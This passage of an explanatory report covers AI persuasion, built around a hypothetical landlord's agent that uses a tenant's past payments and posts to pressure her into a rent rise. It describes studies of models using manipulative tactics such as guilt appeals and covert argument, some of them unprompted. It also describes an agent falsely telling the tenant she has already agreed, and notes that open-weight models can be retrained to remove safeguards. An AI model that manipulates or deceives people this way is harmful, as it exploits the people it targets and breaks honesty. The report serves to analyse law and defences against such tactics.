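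Still, a 50-word message has less room for everything, including personal appeals. The researchers limited length and speed at the same time, so it's impossible to tell which mattered more. They also didn't vary what the AI knew about the person. The AI could evidently win by supplying a lot of information, but it might have won by more if it had also had a file on the person.

The easiest way for Dana's landlord to improve the agent may therefore be to have it write 300 words on repair costs, mortgage rates and demand for flats, without mentioning her review. She would struggle to check 37 claims before replying. A consistency trap could also rely on volume, since software can quote a dozen old messages as quickly as it can list a dozen facts about the market. But quoting her old messages gives her no new information about rents, and nobody knows whether it would persuade her the way other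 information does.

### Signatures and money

All these results concern opinions, whereas Dana's landlord cares mainly about whether she pays. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Signing meant going to a separate web page and entering a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

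Commitment escalation, one of the eight strategies in that experiment, is the closest any of these trials came to a consistency trap. The AI first established values it could claim to share with the person, then got them to state an intention, then asked for an explicit pledge, so that signing looked like the consistent thing to do. The "four walls" encyclopedia seller used much the same method.

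Commitment escalation raised signing by 20.6 points, compared with 16.2 for facts about the issue (the least of any strategy), 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would sign, and 23.7 for letting the AI combine all the strategies. Commitment escalation clearly works, but hardly better than the other strategies. With about 1,000 people per strategy, even its 4.4-point lead over facts about the issue is close to what chance could produce.

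People had also made the pledges only minutes earlier, in the same conversation. Someone who has just typed "yes, I'll sign" can't object that she meant something else or that her circumstances have changed, as Dana can about last year's rent. The AI also increased signing most among people who already supported the petition, whereas Dana's agent needs a concession from someone who disagrees.

The petition trial also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.43 points. The strategies and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the trial could have missed a moderate correlation. But Hackenburg and colleagues specifically call for researchers to test how personalized messages affect behaviour. Personal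 information could affect whether people pay their rent even if it barely changes what they think about rent.

In the debating study's final test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. An AI persuaded them to give about 15 pence more, on average, than professional fundraisers did. Participants also rated the AI well above the fundraisers for getting them to commit step by step, although Hackenburg and colleagues had told it to concentrate on what a donation achieves. The AI may have asked for commitments without being told to, or participants who felt persuaded may simply have rated it highly on everything.

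### Google DeepMind's list of manipulative tactics

The closest evidence on charges of hypocrisy, which are less friendly than requests for a pledge, comes from a study of manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or food supplements, and participants could then back their decision with some of their bonus money. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics on one group and gave it only a hidden goal with another. A third group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

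They looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against outsiders, making them doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The list doesn't include citing people's past or accusing them of contradicting themselves. But an accusation of hypocrisy would presumably often count as an appeal to guilt, and telling Dana that she wrote a message she never wrote might count as making her doubt her perception.

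In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Asking for manipulation usually made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues also found people were less likely to go along with the model in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear.

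That might mean guilt puts people off, as it seems to have done in Fried's recycling experiment. But the model may also have used guilt more often when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random or correct for the number of correlations they tested. The result is little more than a reason to doubt that accusing people is an easy way to win concessions.

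### When the chatbot has to wait for an opening

In all these trials, the researchers chose the topic of conversation, but Kalla and two co-authors let participants choose. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more. During those eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

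The covert weeks had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation (0.034 compared with 0.36 standard deviations). On the study's five-point scale, the effects were 0.05 of a point and about half a point.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a full conversation, and the covert mentions were typically about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat.

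Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the open and covert effects, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for a covert remark in the last day, the effect was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Users with the covert chatbot were also a little more likely to call it biased and less keen to recommend it.

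A company that wanted to set consistency traps for its own users through a general assistant would also have trouble finding openings. Dana's landlord wouldn't, because a demand for more rent starts the conversation, and she has good reason to answer it. Her position is closer to that of the participants in the single open conversation, except that agreeing would cost her £108 a month and cost them nothing.

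### What the AI didn't have

| Trial | What the AI could use about the person | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (political opinions) | A rating and written reasons from minutes earlier, and in some versions nine survey answers | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Values and pledges it drew out during the chat | No |
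| Kalla | The person's view of basic income, and any notes they brought from another AI assistant | Possibly, in the notes |

None of these trials, including the ones with elite debaters and manipulative tactics, reports an AI arguing that a participant had to agree because of something they had done or said before the study. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report whether models that had people's written reasons quoted them back. Kalla's participants could ask the AI they already used to write a handover note, which might have mentioned their past conduct. The note was meant to make the new chatbot useful, and the researchers didn't test whether it made the chatbot more persuasive.

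The missing material matters because the agent asks Dana to defend what she has done, which is different from knowing that she is 34, a fact she doesn't have to defend. The 0.43 points therefore can't be used to estimate how well a consistency trap works, or even to set an upper limit.

Evidence from related research is mixed. Households in Perth cut their electricity use after hearing that it contradicted what they had said, and pledges helped get people to sign petitions. But moral reframing worked poorly, appeals to guilt were associated with less persuasion, and people who feel accused can leave. The most likely outcome seems to be a small average effect that hides larger effects on some people, but this is a guess.

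### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could test consistency traps without deceiving anybody. One obstacle is that most survey topics don't matter much to the people answering. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants instead named a real decision they were facing, and software turned it into a statement to discuss, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." A trial of consistency traps needs a similarly real issue, but one where the participant has something to lose and the other side has something to gain.

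For example, researchers could agree to pay volunteers £10 for a second session, then have an AI ask them to accept £8. Beforehand, the volunteers would donate some of their records, such as posts, purchases and saved chats, after removing anything they wanted to keep private. The researchers would need to set the demand before any software read those records, so that the software couldn't adjust the demand to suit what it found.

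They would then assign each person at random to one of three versions of the conversation:

- The AI quotes true records that bear on the demand, such as an earlier survey the person did for £6, and argues that refusing would be inconsistent.
- The AI quotes just as many true records that have nothing to do with the demand, such as the purchase of a kettle.
- The AI argues for the lower fee without using any records.

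The kettle group gets irrelevant records because people may react to learning that an AI has read their files, however it uses them. Some may feel watched and give in, while others may get annoyed and refuse. Comparing this group with the group without records would show the effect of that reaction, and comparing it with the group whose records are relevant would show what the appeal to consistency adds. All three versions should use the same model, write messages of the same length and make the same number of factual claims, because the word limit had a large effect on the AI's lead over the debaters.

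The main result would be how many people accept £8 by the end of the conversation. Anyone who walks away should count as refusing, and anyone for whom the software found no relevant record should stay in their original group, because dropping either kind of person would make the trap look more effective than it is. Giving everyone Cialdini's questionnaire about consistency beforehand could also show whether the records persuade people who hate to contradict themselves but put off the rest.

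A month later, the researchers would ask whether participants still thought £8 was fair, and separately whether they wanted the other £2 back. Presumably, people who had changed their minds about the fee would let the agreement stand, while people who had only given in to pressure would ask for the money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the Save the Children test, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A landlord might not care if a tenant later regretted signing, since the agreement would already be signed.

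All participants would know from the start that an AI might use their own records to argue with them, and they would get the full £10 in the end. The warning might make them more guarded, but Dana also knows whose agent she is talking to.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

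n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who give in. If 30% would accept £8 without hearing about their past and 35% would accept it after the relevant quotations, n is about 1,370, or roughly 4,100 people for all three groups. Detecting a rise of only two points would take about 25,000, which is still a third of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to test personalization with survey answers.

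## What European law and developers' rules say about such a trap

Nobody has run that trial, but several European laws already cover parts of what the landlord's agent does. Dana lives in England, outside the EU, so suppose she rents the same flat at the same price in an EU country whose tenancy law allows the increase. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is the only one of these laws that specifically bans manipulation by AI systems. It probably wouldn't help her, but an older consumer law that doesn't mention AI might.

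### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a practice when four conditions are all met. First, someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, the techniques have the aim or effect of distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Fourth, this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

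The landlord meets the first condition by using the agent. The second is harder to judge because the Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest definitions, but they aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

There is a good case that openly quoting someone's true records isn't manipulation. Dana can see the quotations, knows who wrote them and can answer. The European Commission describes manipulation as usually covert, and persuasion as giving people accurate, relevant information and arguments that appeal to reason and emotion. It also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

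However, the guidelines extend the ban to techniques that people notice but can't resist. One example is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages that cause significant harm. The guidelines also cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts a consumer's decision. Part of the trap is also covert, because Dana sees three quotations but not the search that produced them or the messages that the agent left out.

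The agent also tells her that she has already accepted the increase in principle, which is false, and that her only choices are to agree or be a hypocrite. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, and the agent has hidden most of them from her. The trap therefore looks more like a deceptive technique than a manipulative one. An agent that quoted the payment and the review, then asked what she thought a fair rent would be, would be using neither technique.

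The ban may not cover a quotation that the software invented by accident. Under the guidelines, a system that incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. A landlord who knew the agent invented messages and kept using it would have a much weaker excuse.

### Is £88 a month significant harm?

The third condition requires a plausible link between the technique and an impaired decision. Authorities can act before harm occurs, and the guidelines let them consider the effect on a particular person when a message is so personalized that its effect on an "average" person would reveal little. They would still need some evidence that quoting people's own words against them can impair their judgement, which the persuasion trials haven't tested.

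Dana's case probably fails the last condition anyway. Paying £88 a month above the market rate would cost her £1,056 a year. The guidelines count financial harm and list factors to weigh, including how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. That loss might put some tenants in arrears but only annoy others. Her informal "yes" would also be easier to undo than a payment to a fraudster.

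A landlord that used the agent on 10,000 tenants might take more than £10 million a year from them. But a large total isn't enough for this ban to apply, because the European Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A persuader that takes a little from each person could therefore avoid the ban, even though low cost per target is one of the main things AI adds to the trap.

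### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

Hating to contradict oneself is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and possibly the one that matters most for a consistency trap, but Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list it. Loneliness isn't listed either, and the guidelines exclude it because anyone may experience it. Being over-indebted or temporarily unemployed may count. If the agent found messages in which Dana worried about her debts, and pressed her harder because of them, Article 5(1)(b) would become relevant. The agent would have to exploit her debts, though, and not merely argue with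 someone who had them.

### Fines, postponements and additions

Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and delay important duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, says some of those duties now start in December 2027 and others in 2028. The amendments also add two bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but neither concerns persuasion. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

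The Act's transparency duties may matter more to tenants. The law firm COBALT notes that they have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure would have helped Laura Mack, who took Olivia for a member of staff, but it wouldn't tell Dana that the agent had searched her posts.

### Seeing or removing a record before the agent uses it

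The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, when the landlord's software collects and searches Dana's records. Its purpose limitation principle requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as its link to the original purpose, the context and the consequences for the person.

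The landlord recorded Dana's payments to manage her tenancy, and mentioning one of them in a discussion about rent is close to that purpose. A chatbot company that saved notes about a user to improve its answers would find it harder to justify using those notes to extract a payment.

Dana's review and post are personal data even though they are public. The landlord needs a legal basis for collecting them, most likely "legitimate interests". That basis requires it to weigh its interests against Dana's and consider what she could reasonably expect. She might expect a landlord to read a review of its own flat, but she would hardly expect it to trace a post about keeping promises that she had written under a pseudonym.

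An organisation that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell them so, no later than its first message if it uses the data to contact them. The landlord could therefore comply by disclosing its source in the same message that quotes Dana's post, which would give her no time to prepare. She would have to exercise her own rights to find out sooner.

| GDPR right | What Dana could do | Main limit |
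|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Ask for a copy of her data, what it is for and where it came from | The landlord has a month to reply, or up to three for complex requests |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correct a false record, or add a statement to an incomplete one | She can't change an accurate quotation because she regrets it |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Make the landlord delete data it no longer needs or holds unlawfully | The landlord can keep what it needs for legal duties or claims, such as rent accounts |
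| Restriction (Article 18) | Suspend most uses of a record while the landlord checks its accuracy or considers her objection | The landlord can still use it for legal claims |
| Objection (Article 21) | Object to uses based on legitimate interests | The landlord can continue if it has compelling grounds that outweigh hers |

Only the right of access would show Dana a record in advance. The right to complete a record helps against selective quotation. If the file says she called 9% fair but omits her condition about the lift, she can have the condition added. The right to restrict processing would do the most to keep a disputed record out of the negotiation.

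These rights work best when a file exists before the argument starts. If the agent searches the web only when Dana objects to the rent, an access request she made the month before would have turned up nothing. She could object in general terms to the landlord using her social media, but she would have to suspect it first. She can also delete the post, but not the copies other people have made.

The right to object is much stronger against direct marketing, because the company has to stop, whatever its reasons. That would help a customer whose insurer used last year's haggling to sell her an extra policy. A demand for more rent under an existing tenancy probably isn't marketing.

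### Guesses about Dana

A note reading "tenant accepts increases" is personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, so it covers an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. Dana could therefore ask to see the note.

Getting the note corrected may be harder. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) treats mistaken AI memories as an accuracy problem under the GDPR. In its example, someone with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, and the software concludes that the allergy has gone. That conclusion is plainly wrong, but a landlord could say that its note only predicts how Dana will respond, and a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out false. She would do better to challenge the wording, because "accepts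 increases" describes an attitude and the file records only one payment.

Loomba and Leong also point out that companies usually keep saved memories in searchable storage, so a note about someone is easier to find and delete than something a model learned in training. They add that California's privacy law expressly treats inferences used to profile consumers as personal information, while the GDPR leaves more room for dispute on that point.

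The EU may limit people's right to see the data held about them. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a package from November 2025 that would amend the GDPR, among other laws. As first proposed, it would let organisations refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A landlord might say that about a tenant who wanted her file for a rent dispute. At present people don't have to give a reason for their request, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in the case of a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist. The GDPR changes were still a proposal in late November 2026, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

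### Pressure from someone with power over your home

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits Dana's case best. It bans aggressive practices, in which a trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and change their decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer, even without threatening force, in a way that leaves them much less able to make an informed decision. Consumer law does not require significant harm, as the European Commission notes in its AI guidelines, so £88 a month could be enough.

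A landlord has power over a tenant because she depends on it for her home. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider its timing and persistence, any abusive language, and any obstacles the trader creates to the consumer using her rights. An agent that answered each of Dana's objections with another old message would be persistent. Calling her a hypocrite might count as abusive, although one mild use of the word probably wouldn't.

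In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice considered couriers who brought customers phone contracts and waited while they signed. The court held that the waiting wasn't aggressive in itself but could become so if, for example, the courier told customers that he might get a bad evaluation from his employer if they delayed. The court was thus willing to count an appeal to the customer's sense of guilt as pressure, even without a threat. A charge of hypocrisy seems to be at least as strong a form of pressure, though it concerns the customer's own character rather than the courier's job.

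The directive also bans misleading practices, including presentations that deceive consumers about their rights even when each fact is correct. If the agent tells Dana that last year's payment means she can't challenge the new rent, she doesn't need to prove that it pressured her. This may be her simplest argument, because the landlord would have to defend what the agent said about her legal position rather than argue about her psychology.

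The directive applies only to traders, which would include a large letting company but might not include a woman letting out her late mother's flat. The "average consumer" is reasonably well informed and observant, which could weaken Dana's case if a court thought such a person would dismiss the charge of hypocrisy. But in *Compass Banca* (2024), the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions.

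### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry over the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones for online services. The regulation could not help Dana yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and it would apply only a year after entering into force.

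Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a similar rule already exists for online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. A landlord's chat window would presumably count. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an argument the agent makes in ordinary sentences, since manipulative interfaces usually rely on things like buttons, defaults and countdown timers.

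The proposal's rules on personalization are narrower. Article 12 would restrict advertising that uses profiles of minors or sensitive data, such as health data. Article 13 would ban harmful personalized prices based on profiling, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. If the landlord chose £1,308 because software predicted that Dana would give in, Article 13 would protect her only if she counted as vulnerable and the landlord knew it. According to the blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it.

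Dana may be slightly more likely to count as vulnerable under the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not just categories such as age. They leave open whether it protects consumers well enough from AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. A consistency trap would be a good example, because only the target is likely to know what a quotation has left out.

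### Dana's actual position in England

The AI Act doesn't apply when an English landlord uses an AI agent on a tenant in England. The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, with much the same rights. It has also kept the ban on aggressive practices, which is the law that fits Dana's case best. That ban is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which defines undue influence in almost the same words as the EU directive. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, without going to court first.

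### What developers tell their models and customers

Under the AI guidelines, companies that provide AI systems should build in safeguards and forbid banned practices in their terms of use. The big developers also have their own rules, which can apply where the harm is too small for the AI Act to cover.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bars a model from steering users towards its own agenda. The 2025 version lists "selective emphasis" as one way of doing so, and the term reasonably describes quoting three messages out of hundreds. But the agenda in Dana's case is the landlord's, so the usage policies are more relevant to her.

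Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people through techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses", and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests, for example through false urgency or threats. The constitution also says that in negotiations, the situation closest to Dana's case, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. An agent following these rules could press for £1,308 and mention last year's payment, but it couldn't honestly tell Dana that she had already agreed.

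The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a warning level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs" and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. A rent dispute falls far short of that level. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses forbids fraud, scams and other deceptive actions, which would cover an invented message more clearly than a selective one. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities tracked in its safety framework in April 2025 and left the subject to its usage rules and the Model Spec.

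None of these documents specifically prohibits using people's own history to argue that they must give in. The general rules on manipulation and deception could cover it, but a model would have to recognise the trap, and each of the agent's sentences might look harmless on its own. A published rule also doesn't show how a model behaves. In Akbulut and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics even when the researchers hadn't asked it to.

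A landlord can avoid all three companies' rules by downloading another developer's open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and running it on its own computers. The licence may forbid manipulation, but the developer can't see the conversations or cut off access, and the landlord can retrain the model to remove any safeguards trained into it. The law still applies to the landlord. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover the practices banned in Article 5.

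## Defences for the target, the product and the regulator

Laws and company rules mostly work before or after a conversation, but the target has to answer the AI persuader during it. A defence can interrupt any of the five steps the persuader takes to force a concession: finding records of the target's past, choosing what to quote, reading a principle into the quotes, claiming that the principle requires the concession, and insisting that the target must agree or be a hypocrite.

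No published trial seems to have tested a defence against this tactic. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the defence against other kinds of AI or targeted persuasion, and "partly tested" means they have tried only part of it or something similar.

| Defence | Step it breaks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the full record | Selecting | Only proposed |
| Separating the act from the principle | Reading in a principle | Only proposed |
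| Saying what she now thinks, and why | Agree or be a hypocrite | Only proposed |
| Returning to the question in dispute | Linking to the demand | Only proposed |
| Delaying the decision | Agree or be a hypocrite | Only proposed |
| Limits on using stored memories to persuade | Finding | Only proposed |
| Showing the record behind an argument | Selecting, reading in a principle | Only proposed |
| Ban on keeping concessions for later bargaining | Finding | Only proposed |
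| Caps on message length and speed | None directly, but fewer records fit in a message | Partly tested |
| An assistant that checks arguments | Every step after finding | Partly tested |
| Warnings and training | Whichever step the target learns to spot | Tested, with mixed results |
| Disclosing the persuader's aim and instructions | Selecting, if the notice describes the search | Tested for aim and instructions, not for the search |

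### Dana's reply

The agent has just cited Dana's payment, review and post, and told her that refusing £1,308 would be hypocritical. Before defending herself, she writes, "Please send me the whole review and the whole post, with their dates. What else of mine did you search?"

Asking first is sensible because the agent may have misquoted her or left out a condition. The Swedish experiments with altered survey answers also suggest that when people start to justify a false record, they can shift their views towards it.

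The agent sends Dana both texts, which are genuine, and says that her payment still shows she accepts increases. "I paid because I had nowhere else to go," Dana answers. "That shows I could be made to pay £1,200, not that I think rents should keep rising." Her answer separates what she did from the principle the agent read into it. A less flattering reason, such as haste or ignorance of the tribunal, would work equally well if it were true.

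The agent points out that the tenant raised no objection at the time. She replies, "Last year I thought I had to pay whatever the landlord asked. I've changed my mind because I looked up similar flats, and they cost about £1,220. Why is this one worth £88 more?"

That question brings her back to the actual dispute, and she may not like the answer. If the cheaper flats are all smaller than hers, she will have a real argument to consider.

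The agent doesn't answer the question and asks Dana to confirm the new rent by this evening. "I won't agree to a rent in this chat," she replies. "Please send the formal notice, and I'll answer once I've had it checked." The delay lets her search her own messages for whatever the agent left out and talk to someone who isn't trying to raise her rent. But she has to apply to the tribunal before the new rent starts.

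Her questions are everyday versions of the critical questions for arguments from commitment. Asking them takes effort, though, and each time she answers one old message, the agent can produce another with almost none. If she is tired, she can skip the records, ask why the flat is worth £1,308, and refuse to decide today.

### When "I have changed my mind" is enough

Someone is inconsistent when they hold two positions that conflict. Once Dana withdraws one of them, the charge of inconsistency no longer applies, even if her reasons are bad. Her new position may still be wrong, but whether it is depends on the facts about rents.

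A signed contract still binds a person who changes their mind about it. Suppose Dana signs an agreement in January to rent a parking space for a year at £50 a month, then sells her car in March. She can sincerely say, without being inconsistent, that she no longer thinks the space is worth £50. She still owes the money, because her signature gave the owner a right to it. The owner, the law or a term in the agreement can release her.

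Unsigned promises can create similar claims. If Dana tells a neighbour she will pay half the cost of mending a shared fence, and he then hires a builder, telling him she has changed her mind does not settle what she owes him. None of the agent's three records contains a promise like that to her landlord.

### What product makers could change

A developer could stop its software from using stored memories to persuade people. This would block the tactic at its first step, at least for records the software holds, but it would also stop some welcome reminders. Suppose a man tells his assistant in January that he wants to give up smoking, and in March asks where to buy cigarettes nearby. If the assistant reminds him of his goal, it is using his past words to influence him, and he may be grateful.

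A narrower rule could allow reminders that the user has asked for and forbid using memories to win something for the company or another business. The distinction would be hard to enforce, because the seller of a £900 coaching course would say it was only helping the customer reach his own goal. Neither rule would cover a public review or the landlord's accounts. Tools such as Attribution Shield act earlier, by trying to keep sensitive notes out of memory.

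Developers could also require an agent that argues from someone's past to show the original record, the text around it, and whether each claim is the person's own words or a guess generated by the software. Readers could then see that a note such as "tenant accepts increases" was a guess. The agent should also show how many records contradict the claim, because a link to a rare exception would be accurate but misleading.

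This has drawbacks too. The surrounding text may contain a friend's secrets, and a link can make a misleading quotation look more trustworthy. People also won't read much of it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 12 people try an early version of a tool that flags manipulation in chats. The participants liked short tags beneath the messages but rarely used a side panel listing everything the tool had found, which some described as overwhelming. An agent that quotes Dana's review should therefore probably show the date and the missing sentence directly beneath the quotation.

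A ban on keeping records of concessions for later bargaining would target memories like the one in MERIT, the research system for selling insurance. The ban could cover the discounts a customer asked for and the offers she considered, but not the price she agreed, which both sides need for their accounts and for any dispute. So the landlord would still know that Dana had paid £1,200, and could still guess what she would accept. The ban would also hurt customers who had haggled their way to a good deal, because they would have to start again every year. If it applied to both sides, Dana's own assistant would have to delete its record that the landlord once came down from 8% to 6%. Restricting only businesses would be fairer, because they can compare the bargaining of thousands of customers.

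Some evidence supports capping the length and speed of an AI's messages, because an AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did. A cap would stop the landlord's agent from sending Dana a dozen old messages at once. But even a 50-word cap would allow the accusation she received, and it would often cut the context that makes a quotation fair. It would also prevent an assistant from giving the long answer needed to explain a lease. Limiting how often an agent may repeat a demand after someone has refused it might work better, but nobody has tested this, and the agent would have fewer chances to clear up a misunderstanding.

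### What labels and warnings have achieved

Telling people that a message comes from an AI barely makes it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This effect did not differ significantly between people told that an AI wrote the message, people told that a human expert wrote it, and people who saw no label.

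In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found the same with a live chatbot and 1,500 UK adults. Conversations with an unlabelled chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points, and the rise was essentially the same with a prominent AI label, at 13.1 points. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a particular position, use facts and evidence, and hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. The label probably gave people no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

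A more general warning can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present it selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's political attitudes by 48%. That was about two points out of 100, because many of the conversations didn't move people far even without a warning. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

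Other warnings have failed. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues matched political adverts to people's openness to new experiences and put a pop-up warning on half of the matched adverts. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, the pop-up lowered ratings of the adverts' persuasiveness by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points on a five-point scale, which is too little to matter. In the later studies, people read in the pop-up that the advert's style seemed tailored to appeal to them, and Carrella and colleagues suggest that some may have taken this as confirmation that the advert suited them.

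*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which warnings also failed. The 2,582 participants wrote about social issues, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences and favoured one side. The attitudes of those who had the AI moved towards that side. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they tried warning people about the bias beforehand and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped".

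The successful warnings told people that a chatbot openly making a case might have an undisclosed motive, so they could discount what it said. It may be harder to discount an advert that simply sounds appealing, or a sentence you have just helped to write. Dana's own review could be hard to discount for a similar reason, so we can't assume that a warning would halve the effect of a consistency trap.

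A tenant knows her landlord's agent wants more rent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that earlier research found disclosure adds little when the persuasive aim is already obvious. But a notice saying "this agent searched 784 of your posts and chose three" would tell her something she had no way of knowing.

The wording of a notice may matter too. In one of three experiments set in medicine, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that telling people how often an AI was wrong did more to stop them following its bad advice than telling them how often it was right. If an agent misquotes people one time in 20, the notice should probably say that rather than say the agent is 95% accurate.

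### Practising on a weaker version

Inoculation gives people a weak example of a persuasive trick, and an answer to it, before they meet the real thing. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying it to AI, and describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The videos covered false dichotomies, in which someone offers two options, such as "agree or be a hypocrite", as if there were no others.

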